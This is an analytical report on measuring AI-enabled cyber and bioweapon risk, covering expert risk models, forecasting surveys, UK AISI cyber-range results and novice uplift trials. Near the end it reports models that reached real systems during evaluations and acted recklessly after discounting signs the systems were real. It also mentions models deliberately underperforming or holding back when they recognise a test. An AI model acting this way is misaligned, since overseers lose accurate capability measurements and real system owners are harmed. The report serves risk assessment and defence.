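The two scenarios in which risk fell, espionage by a top state agency and ransomware attacks on large companies, are a good reason to heed the warning. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. When a baseline includes a small chance of very high values, cutting off that tail lowers the average even if nothing about the attack has changed. The same effect lowered some individual factors in scenarios where the total rose, so the estimated increases may be too small.

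The largest increase from late-2025 AI was in amateur phishing, where the simulated experts cited AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about targets. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, so this estimate depends on Claude's prior assumptions about AI and phishing. It also fits poorly with the phishing evidence from Lukošiūtė and Swanda.

### When multiplying misleads

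The formula requires the chance of passing each stage among actors who have reached it. Separate tests usually measure something else, such as the share of all participants who pass. Suppose the four chances in the example are pass rates from four separate tests. If the 10% of people who pass stage 4 also pass every other stage, then 10% can complete the pathway, about twice the product of the four rates. If they all fail stage 1, nobody can. The same four results are compatible with any overall chance from 0% to 10%.

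SaferAI's method deals with this by asking experts for the chance that each stage succeeds given that the previous one did. This is the right question but hard to answer, because the expert has to picture an attacker who is better or luckier than average. AI adds another source of correlation. If evaluators fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, the estimates for every stage could be too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility in their calculation would add more uncertainty than any other factor.

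Attackers can also try again, and their chance of success then depends on how much they have to repeat. In the example, someone who had to start from the beginning each time would have about a 39% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. If they instead had one attempt at each of the first three stages and, after passing those, ten attempts at stage 4, their chance of passing stage 4 would rise from 0.1 to 0.65, and their chance of completing the pathway would rise from about 5% to 32%.

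Help at the last stage was worth far more than help at the first when the attacker had one try, but these retries make the two almost equal. With ten attempts available at stage 4, adding 0.3 to each attempt's chance of success raises the overall chance from 32% to 48%, while adding 0.3 at stage 1 raises it to 47%. An evaluator who tests each stage once and calls the lowest score the bottleneck could therefore be wrong about any attacker who can try again after failing.

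Treating the attempts as independent probably underestimates the attacker's chance of success. Touzet and colleagues point out that an attacker who has failed 100 times can use those failures to design the next attempt, unless the defenders have noticed and shut the attacker out.

Another complication is that an attacker who gets stuck may find a different route. Suppose that there is a second way to pass stage 4, with an independent chance of 0.3. The chance that at least one of the two works is

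1 − (1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.3) = 0.37

and the chance for the whole pathway rises to 0.18, nearly four times the original figure, without any help from AI. SaferAI's method can include alternatives like this if the analyst knows about them. Some risk models also add a small allowance for unknown routes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. Their stage calculation could therefore underestimate how often determined attackers succeed.

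Other assumptions push the estimate up. Murray and colleagues assume that defences stay as they are while attackers improve, and that attackers can use all of the AI model's capabilities, as if its safeguards did not work. They also treat the four factors as separate, although they affect one another. If a kind of attack becomes more profitable, it will attract more criminals, and large losses will persuade victims to spend more on security.

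Finally, an expert who thinks about a typical incident may underestimate the average damage. If 99 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $11 million. SaferAI's researchers suspect that damage per attack follows a similar pattern and recommend estimating extreme losses separately.

### Did the experts have enough to go on?

The experts had doubts about the benchmarks. Many found it hard to say what a model's success at technical security tasks implied about its ability to get the victim to pay, which is one stage of the ransomware scenario. Some argued that AI models used to be good at most things or at few, so a model that coded well usually negotiated well too. They thought this link had weakened as developers put more effort into training models on technical problems.

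They had similar trouble with the number of attackers. Some thought the main obstacles to joining an established ransomware operation were gaining its trust and paying a deposit. A model that can solve every task in Cybench doesn't obviously help with either.

The experts' estimates rose more steeply with progress on BountyBench than on Cybench. This may be because BountyBench is more relevant to real attacks, or because the tasks chosen from it covered a wider range of difficulty. Some answers were also odd. One expert put a factor at a third of its level without AI, and another gave the same estimate for every level of capability.

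SaferAI's method does not depend on these two benchmarks. Analysts could instead use results from uplift studies or red-team exercises, which Murray and colleagues accept are more comprehensive. They chose benchmarks because the alternatives are expensive and go out of date with each new AI model. Some studies are also impossible in practice, since nobody can run a realistic trial of a state agency spying on a defence company. Laying out the stages at least shows where a better test would help most, but it does not make the current estimates for those stages more reliable. For now, all the measurements of AI in this detailed account of harm pathways come from two skill tests.

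A more basic objection is that experts could be told what an AI model can do and asked how much damage to expect. They could then allow for retries, new defences and changes in criminal behaviour without anyone writing equations for these factors. Murray and colleagues see some merit in this. When they divide a scenario into parts, they inevitably leave out possibilities that an expert might have considered. Experts may also have different mechanisms in mind when they answer narrow questions, so the combined estimate could describe an attack that none of them would find believable.

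They still prefer separate questions for the most complicated factor, the chance of success. Each question is easier to answer, and the results show defenders where to focus. If two experts disagree about the total, they can trace the disagreement to a particular stage. These are good reasons to use the method for planning, but they don't show that its totals are more accurate. To find that out, someone would have to ask similar panels the two kinds of question and compare their answers with later events.

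### Forecasts of biological risk

Researchers have used both approaches in biology, where there are very few attacks to learn from. In GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti divides the risk into six parameters. These range from the number of people with the resources and intent, through their technical and operational success rates, to the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths. Righetti estimates them from past cases, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with specialists.

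Righetti starts with a hypothetical result about people, for instance that AI increases the share of science undergraduates who can complete a demanding laboratory task by ten percentage points, and then estimates how much more likely a lone attacker would be to cause an epidemic. This avoids having to guess what a quiz score means for a novice. But the problem of correlation returns, because the undergraduates who gain the skill may not be the people who would want to misuse it.

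Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked about the final outcome directly. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Expected deaths would then rise from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500.

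Most participants did not expect AI to reach this level until after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. But OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5%.

A later survey from the same institute found a lower figure. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters some months after o3's result. The forecasters' median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition now also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The panels were different, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, but it does suggest that the fivefold increase in the first survey is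 a poor guide to how people judge the risk once a model has actually achieved the test result. The forecasters also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 0.005% to 1%.

Parry and colleagues could check one of the forecasts, because they had asked participants to predict the results of a laboratory trial with novices. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would complete the three main tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, while the generalists with strong forecasting records forecast 16%. The differences between these groups could be due to chance, but the result is a reason not to assume that the people who know a stage best can predict how novices will do at it.

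The trial result changed the risk forecasts only a little. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. Their median estimate of the risk was then 0.7%, a little over twice their earlier 0.3%. In the simple formula, making one necessary stage five times as likely to succeed would make the harm five times as likely. A smaller increase makes sense if much of the risk comes from outside a single pathway for novices, from skilled people who don't need the help or from laboratory accidents, which the survey's definition included.

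Defences also affected the estimates. In the first survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a difficult virology task. With stronger safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening by companies that sell synthetic genetic material, the figure fell to 0.4%. If the experts are right, an estimate based only on the model's capability could be three times too high.

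### What older industries do with such estimates

Engineers in the nuclear industry have combined probabilities in this way since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Touzet and colleagues describe as the first systematic use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the risk of an accident. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows the possible consequences, while a fault tree starts with a failure and works back through the combinations of causes that could produce it. In 1979, a series of equipment failures and human errors led to the accident at Three Mile Island. Traditional safety analysis had struggled to predict accidents like this because it concentrated on a few severe events chosen in advance.

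Regulators kept the traditional analysis alongside the new one. A nuclear plant must still be able to withstand certain accidents, such as a major break in a coolant pipe, however unlikely they are. Aviation also uses both kinds of analysis. An aircraft must be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off. The American aviation regulator also requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to once in 114,155 years of continuous flight.

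Nuclear engineers can test components and draw on decades of operating records, while SaferAI has to rely much more on expert opinion. Cyber attackers also adapt when defenses are added, unlike mechanical parts such as pumps. Touzet and colleagues note that this adaptation can quickly make a model based on past attacks obsolete.

The US Navy's submarine safety programme is stricter still, and does not accept probability estimates as grounds for certifying a submarine because nobody can verify them. Engineers must instead provide evidence from observations, measurements or tests that the hull will stay watertight. They do use probabilities for new technologies, for example to estimate the fire risk from lithium-ion batteries and improve the design. SaferAI's figures seem suited to similar uses, such as deciding which stage to test next or where to add a safeguard.

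Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to provide firm guarantees as well as estimates, but they concede that current AI systems are too poorly understood for guarantees. The nearest equivalent is the capability thresholds in developers' policies, which set a fixed limit without estimating a probability. These thresholds offer much weaker assurance than a hull test, because attackers may have better tools than the evaluators did.

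## What do simulated network attacks show that single tasks do not?

Multiplying the results for separate stages requires an assumption about how success at one stage affects success at the next. A cyber range avoids that assumption for the stages it covers, because a model has to attempt them in sequence and deal with its own earlier mistakes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs several ranges as well as a suite of single security tasks, and has tested some models on both.

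AISI started with single tasks. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the public capture-the-flag tasks AISI had adapted were unrealistic, were too simple for advanced AI, and poorly represented the monitoring on a defended network. AISI therefore began building its own networks, guided partly by the needs of AI risk modelling.

### Task length and steps

Each task in AISI's suite is self-contained and has a length, which is the time a human expert would need to do it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. It uses a model's success rates across the suite to estimate the model's 80% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a time horizon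 of 16 minutes.

That figure is based on a limit per task of 2.5 million tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write. AISI keeps the limit low to compare old models with new ones, and accepts that this understates what the new ones can do.

Because the suite contains many tasks, AISI can use it to track progress. In November 2025, it estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold in a year. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. AISI had too few ranges to estimate a similar trend from them.

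On a range, AISI counts how many steps of an attack the model completes and how often it completes them all. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, starting after the attacker has gained access and ending with control of the whole network. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

A model may complete two-thirds of the steps in a simulated attack and still have most of the work left, because some steps take much longer than others. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, one of the two ranges. AISI estimated that those 22 steps would take a human expert about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. The remaining ten would then take about eight hours, or roughly three times as long per step on average.

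The 14-hour estimate is uncertain. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* put the human time for the same range at 20 hours and gave no reason for the higher figure. On either estimate, The Last Ones takes longer than the longest task in the suite, which takes 12 hours.

Results on a range also depend heavily on the token budget. The paper found that each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps. For Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised the average from 9.8 steps to about 16. The person running the model needs no extra technical skill to get this improvement. AISI saw no sign of a plateau, so the model could probably score higher with more than 100 million tokens.

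### From 1.7 steps to a complete attack

| Date | Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 (model release) | GPT-4o | The Last Ones | 1.7 steps on average, with 10 million tokens |
| February 2026 (model release) | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 9.8 steps on average, with 10 million tokens |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 22 steps on average; finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
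| By May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| By May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts |
| By May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Never finished |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished in all 11 completed runs |
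| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished in all 12 runs |

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. On average, it completed as many steps as the best run of any earlier model in AISI's paper, though with a budget of up to 100 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish a range. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

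The newer version of Mythos Preview was a later stage of the same model, and AISI points out that capabilities can jump without a new release. Each version had only ten attempts, so the rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. The result on Cooling Tower is better evidence of a change, because no model had finished that range before.

A model that fails early in a range never attempts the later stages. When Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in April, it got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI could not tell how well it would have handled the industrial part. Evaluators can test every stage if they use separate tasks.

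### A network with no planted weakness

Unlike AISI's first ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path that staff put there for models to find. It simulates the office network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research, and the network follows many practices that security experts recommend. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI wanted to test whether a model could find and use an attack path without help, according to its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

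AISI tested three models, all from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 11 runs, and an infrastructure problem ended a twelfth early. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time. Its median run time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The medians for GPT-6 Astra were 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

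Rodriguez and colleagues proposed measuring how far AI lowers the cost of each phase of an attack. That would require comparing prices like these with the cost of hiring people to do the same work. A range gives only one price for the whole attack, however, so it can't show which phase became cheaper.

AISI also observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, running experiments to check them, and building or repairing their own tools, which it had never seen models do in its ranges. A capture-the-flag task gives a model less reason to work this way, because the puzzle always has an answer and the model knows roughly where to look. In Zero Energy, the models had no guarantee that a way in existed.

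Simulated network attacks are directly relevant to OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws, or by devising and carrying out a new strategy against a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Single tasks can provide evidence that a model can find flaws, but testing a whole strategy requires something like a range. In AISI's view, its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

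*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security testing company Irregular, concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. It found, however, that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both findings can be right, because Zero Energy follows many good practices but has no security staff watching it. They suggest that testers mean different things by "hardened", a word that OpenAI's threshold depends on.

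### Did the single tasks predict the range results?

Published results on both single tasks and simulated network attacks exist for only a few models. The percentages in the first three rows of the table below are the models' success rates on AISI's expert-level tasks. Those for the last two models are Irregular's averages on individual challenges in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws.

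| Model | Single tasks | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | Did not finish The Last Ones |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 73% or 68.6% | Finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | Finished The Last Ones in 2, later 3, of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% and 85% | Never finished Zero Energy |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% and 100% | Finished Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs |

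The two kinds of test gave similar results for the models of spring 2026. GPT-5.4 was clearly behind on single tasks and did not finish the range, while Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were close to each other on both. The figures are not precise enough to rank those two. AISI's April post gave Mythos Preview 73% on expert tasks, but gentic.news reported 68.6% from AISI's later comparison with GPT-5.5. That 4.4-point difference for the same model is larger than the 2.8-point gap between the two models in the later comparison. gentic.news also reported two successes for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, while AISI reported three in May.

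AISI's single tasks alone would have alerted an evaluator to a change at about the same time as the simulated network attacks. At the rate of progress up to February, a model with Sonnet 4.5's time horizon of 16 minutes would need about 23 months of improvement to reach eight hours. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and by May 2026 Mythos Preview had completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 had done the same for five of them. The trend up to February did not predict the jump in either kind of test.

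The single tasks revealed much less of the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra than Zero Energy did. On Irregular's individual challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher in network attack and 15 points higher in finding and exploiting flaws, but it always solved Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Google had seen a similar gap a year earlier, when Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of its hard single challenges and none of its multi-stage ones.

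Chaining alone can produce large gaps like this. Suppose that an attack has 32 equally difficult steps and that one failure ends it. A model with a chance p of passing each step then finishes with probability

P(finish) = p³²

| Chance of passing each step | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 85% | 0.6% |
| 94% | 14% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 100% | 100% |

A rise of about two percentage points in the success rate at each step doubles the completion rate from 30% to 60%, and a small suite of tasks could easily miss such a rise. Real attacks depend less on each step succeeding because attackers can retry or take another route, but the calculation shows why results on a range can still be far apart when a suite is nearly saturated.

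Reliability may be only part of the explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol could also have failed on Zero Energy because the range is longer than a single task, has stronger defences than the earlier ranges, or has no planted route. The experiments and tool-building that AISI observed suggest the newer models were also better at deciding what to try. If so, the range measured an ability that single tasks barely test, and a model with perfect scores on every component could still have failed.

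The comparison is also limited because Irregular's challenges and AISI's range come from different testers. A harder set of single tasks might have separated the two models just as clearly. A count of complete solutions also does not show how far GPT-5.6 Sol got, whereas the number of steps completed on The Last Ones showed Opus 4.6 making progress well before any model finished.

In these cases, single tasks ranked the models in roughly the right order, and ranges showed how the differences between models affected a whole attack. This evidence is modest, covering five models and two networks, but it supports using ranges to test whether a model can complete an attack. It is also a reason to distrust estimates made by multiplying separate task scores.

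### What Zero Energy left out

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results describe what the models can do, which may be more than the public could get from them. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky. An estimate of misuse would have to account for these protections and the chance that someone defeats them or steals the model.

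The network had no security team to notice the attack and respond. AISI had warned in April that its ranges lacked active defenders and that models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It planned to add monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy had stronger security controls than The Last Ones, but no one monitored it. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, AISI says the results do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network.

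Irregular's single tasks cover part of this gap. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on challenges about evading detection, a skill Zero Energy did not require, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, so the newer model had hardly improved. In the CyberPersistBench tests, models also succeeded much less often on tasks with security controls switched on. A defended range might therefore have been considerably harder for the Astra models, although single tasks had already proved a poor guide to the size of such differences.

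A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to the inside of the network than AISI had intended, though they had no login details. This makes it harder to know whether they could have broken in from outside. The error probably does not explain the difference between the models, since KBY Technologies describes it as affecting them generally.

Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. AISI also ran every test on the same network. A model with a true success rate of 78% on that network would solve it 12 times in a row about 5% of the time, so the runs establish a high success rate there, but we learn little from them about how the rate would vary between companies. Testing the model once on each of 12 different networks would be more informative about that variation than repeating the test on one network.

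A range also does not define the actor in a threat model. AISI's tests measure what a model does by itself, so they are most relevant to someone who can pay for the computing but lacks the skill to guide the attack. A professional team might work faster with the model than either could alone, and a range without human participants does not measure that. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and its data on token budgets support this view.

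### How long does a range last?

AISI's single tasks became too easy first. By May 2026, success rates without the token limit were so high that AISI could no longer calculate time horizons. The low limit keeps the suite usable for comparisons, but the scores then describe models under a restriction that an attacker would have no reason to accept. OpenAI has reached the same ceiling on the cyber benchmark ExploitBench, where it reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

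The Last Ones took more models to solve than Zero Energy, but Mythos Preview finished it within about two months of Opus 4.6. AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) reports that this caught the institute off guard. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

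Evaluators can still use a range that models always solve to compare the models' speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both had perfect success rates on Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 64% lower and its median cost was 61% lower. These differences matter to an attacker with many targets, but they will not help AISI find out which better-defended networks the models could also break into.

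Perfect results make Zero Energy less useful for ranking future models, but they also give defenders evidence that similar networks need better protection.

### The NCSC's response

On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It warns that progress in AI has changed the risk calculation for every organisation, and that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is likely to be out of date.

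KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks. Companies that don't meet Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework, two British security standards, are the most exposed. The NCSC adds that defenders could probably detect such attacks, and that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It advises companies to remove unnecessary connections to the internet, install security updates within hours, and replace old systems that nobody can maintain or monitor.

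The NCSC's advice goes beyond the test result. AISI measured success on one simulated network, and the NCSC combined that with its knowledge of how real organisations protect themselves. A domain score could hardly have supported such specific advice, because it would not have shown that the models could complete an attack on a network with reasonable security.

The NCSC also expects similar capability to reach open-weight models, which anyone can download, during 2027. It bases this on AISI's finding that such models are four to six months behind the leading ones. Part of the evidence for that gap comes from 70 single tasks in AISI's suite, on which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months before it. If open-weight models match the Astra models on single tasks in 2027, they might still fail on a network like Zero Energy, as GPT-5.6 Sol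 did. The date is a sensible basis for planning, but tests on simulated networks would check it better than single tasks do.

### When a test reaches real systems

Unlike quizzes, realistic cyber tests give a capable model tools and a target, so an error in the surrounding software can put real systems within the model's reach. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations. In most of these cases, the models used only basic methods.

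One was the OpenAI evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI has since said that Astra, which was unreleased at the time, was not involved.

Anthropic disclosed four cases between July 30 and September 9. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to hide it. AISI reported a separate incident from its own testing.

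Anthropic's cases required both an environment that was not properly isolated and a model reckless enough to continue once it had reason to think the systems were real. Evaluators should probably not rely on isolation or the model's caution alone. Complicated networks are difficult to set up without errors, and the extra access in Zero Energy also came from a configuration error, though its consequences were much milder.

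The incidents, though unplanned, also confirm that models can break into some real systems, which no simulation could establish. They do not provide a success rate, because no one has published a count of the real systems that models tried and failed to enter. This makes them hard to compare with 12 successes out of 12.

In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken further unintended actions on real websites (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, October 2026). OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists monitoring of everything the model does in a run, including its written reasoning, and an alignment test that can block a model from internal use, but does not present either measure as a direct response to the Hugging Face case.

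AISI has used AI models to search its own research cloud for configuration errors, and it fixed weaknesses that the search revealed. The methods that required more human work produced the most useful findings. AISI presents the exercise as a case study for other defenders and plans to repeat it as models improve.

Cutting off the internet makes a test safer but less realistic, since real attackers have internet access, as Gekker and colleagues pointed out. Evaluators who report results from an isolated range therefore need to say what the model could reach, just as AISI reports its token budget and the state of the safeguards.

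## Do high biology scores mean real help for novices?

A model can attempt a complete cyberattack in simulation because all the work happens on computers. In biology, somebody has to do much of the work by hand, and a model's score on biology questions does not measure whether its user could do that work. Researchers investigate this with uplift studies, but in most of them participants write plans or answer questions, and very few have tested novices in a laboratory.

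### Written plans

In a red-team exercise published in 2024, the research institute RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, randomly assigning each to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts then rated how viable the plans were. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.64), as noted in Amazon's study *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). But with 15 teams, the exercise could detect only a very large effect. The models also dated from the summer of 2023 and refused some requests.

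OpenAI ran a larger trial, also published in 2024, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. If the difference between the groups was real, GPT-4 helped people with more expertise more than it helped novices.

Some later studies have found much larger effects. CSIS reports that AISI tested whether people without expertise could write a feasible virology protocol, and that those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of success of those with only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. For example, if 20% of people succeeded with the internet alone, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175,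 or a success rate of 54%. CSIS adds that the result is evidence about writing a protocol, not about producing anything.

Developers also run similar trials. In several of Anthropic's, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the control group had only basic internet resources. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares results from developers' system cards, records a 1.97-fold gain in raw protocol scores for a 2025 model, Claude Opus 4.5. The participants in that trial had doctorates, so it is better evidence about experts than novices. The result for the next model, Opus 4.6, was lower, perhaps because the model was less helpful or because it recognised the trial as a test and held back.

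Amazon's study was the largest of this kind, with 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. Some planned without a model, some planned with one, and some wrote a plan without a model and used one to revise it the next day. Experts graded each stage without knowing which plans had involved a model.

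Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, both when people planned from scratch and when they revised. Biology did not meet this standard, although the experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% of the biology cases. The radiological part did meet it, so the method could detect an effect. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model fell below the threshold when it was tested again. Requiring both kinds of improvement reduces false alarms, but it would miss a model that helps people only when they plan from scratch.

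A much smaller trial supports only a weak conclusion. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with a rival model, Kimi K3, in a trial where novices planned a laboratory project. The results were not statistically significant and included a large outlier. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. But comparing two models with each other cannot measure how much either helps novices beyond what they could do with the internet alone, and a trial with so few people could easily miss help that reaches only some users.

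AISI's participants had to write one protocol, while Amazon's had to plan a series of stages, from obtaining resources to avoiding detection. A model might help a lot with the protocol but still leave the rest of the plan unconvincing. The two studies also used different models, participants and graders, so the difference in tasks is only one possible reason for their different results. In every planning study, the grade is an expert's opinion of a document. As Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can ethically test an attack plan by carrying it out.

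### Similar models, different work

Two studies published in February 2026 come closer to showing what a biology score means for a novice. In both, participants had access to leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. One was done on computers and the other in a laboratory.

In the computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than threefold. According to the abstract, participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology exercise for which everyone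 had received the key research paper, so the control group did not have to search for it.

Zhang and colleagues compared novices with experts on four benchmarks, and novices with models outscored the experts on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for expert virologists and 5.1% for novices with only the internet. The comparison may favor the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Most of the written and multiple-choice results came from the same ten people, who alternated between working with and without models. Some participants had experience testing language models, which an ordinary novice would lack.

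Even with these advantages, the novices often did worse than the models alone. On one molecular biology benchmark, the best model scored 49%, but novices using models scored 25%. Sometimes the novices saw a correct answer but didn't rely on it. A model's score when tested alone would therefore overstate how well these novices could do with its help, even on the benchmark's own questions.

For the laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the research group Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and worked on five tasks with harmless materials. They had unlimited attempts, but no protocols or teachers. The researchers randomly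 assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models with their safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

The main outcome was success at three core tasks: growing cells, cloning DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without models (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant (P = 0.759). Most forecasters had expected far more of the people with models to succeed.

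Both studies used similar models, so a difference between AI generations cannot explain their contrasting results. High scores on biology questions were a fair sign that a model could help novices answer such questions, but a poor sign that it would help them complete a laboratory workflow. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both studies, also suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

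### What the null result hides

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core workflow. The researchers had chosen the sample size by assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. With so few successes, the trial could detect only a large effect. Five people in the internet group succeeded, so about 13 in the model group would have had to succeed for the P value to fall below 0.05, a success rate of 17%, roughly two and a half times the internet group's. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

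In the main result, the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. On these figures alone, models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

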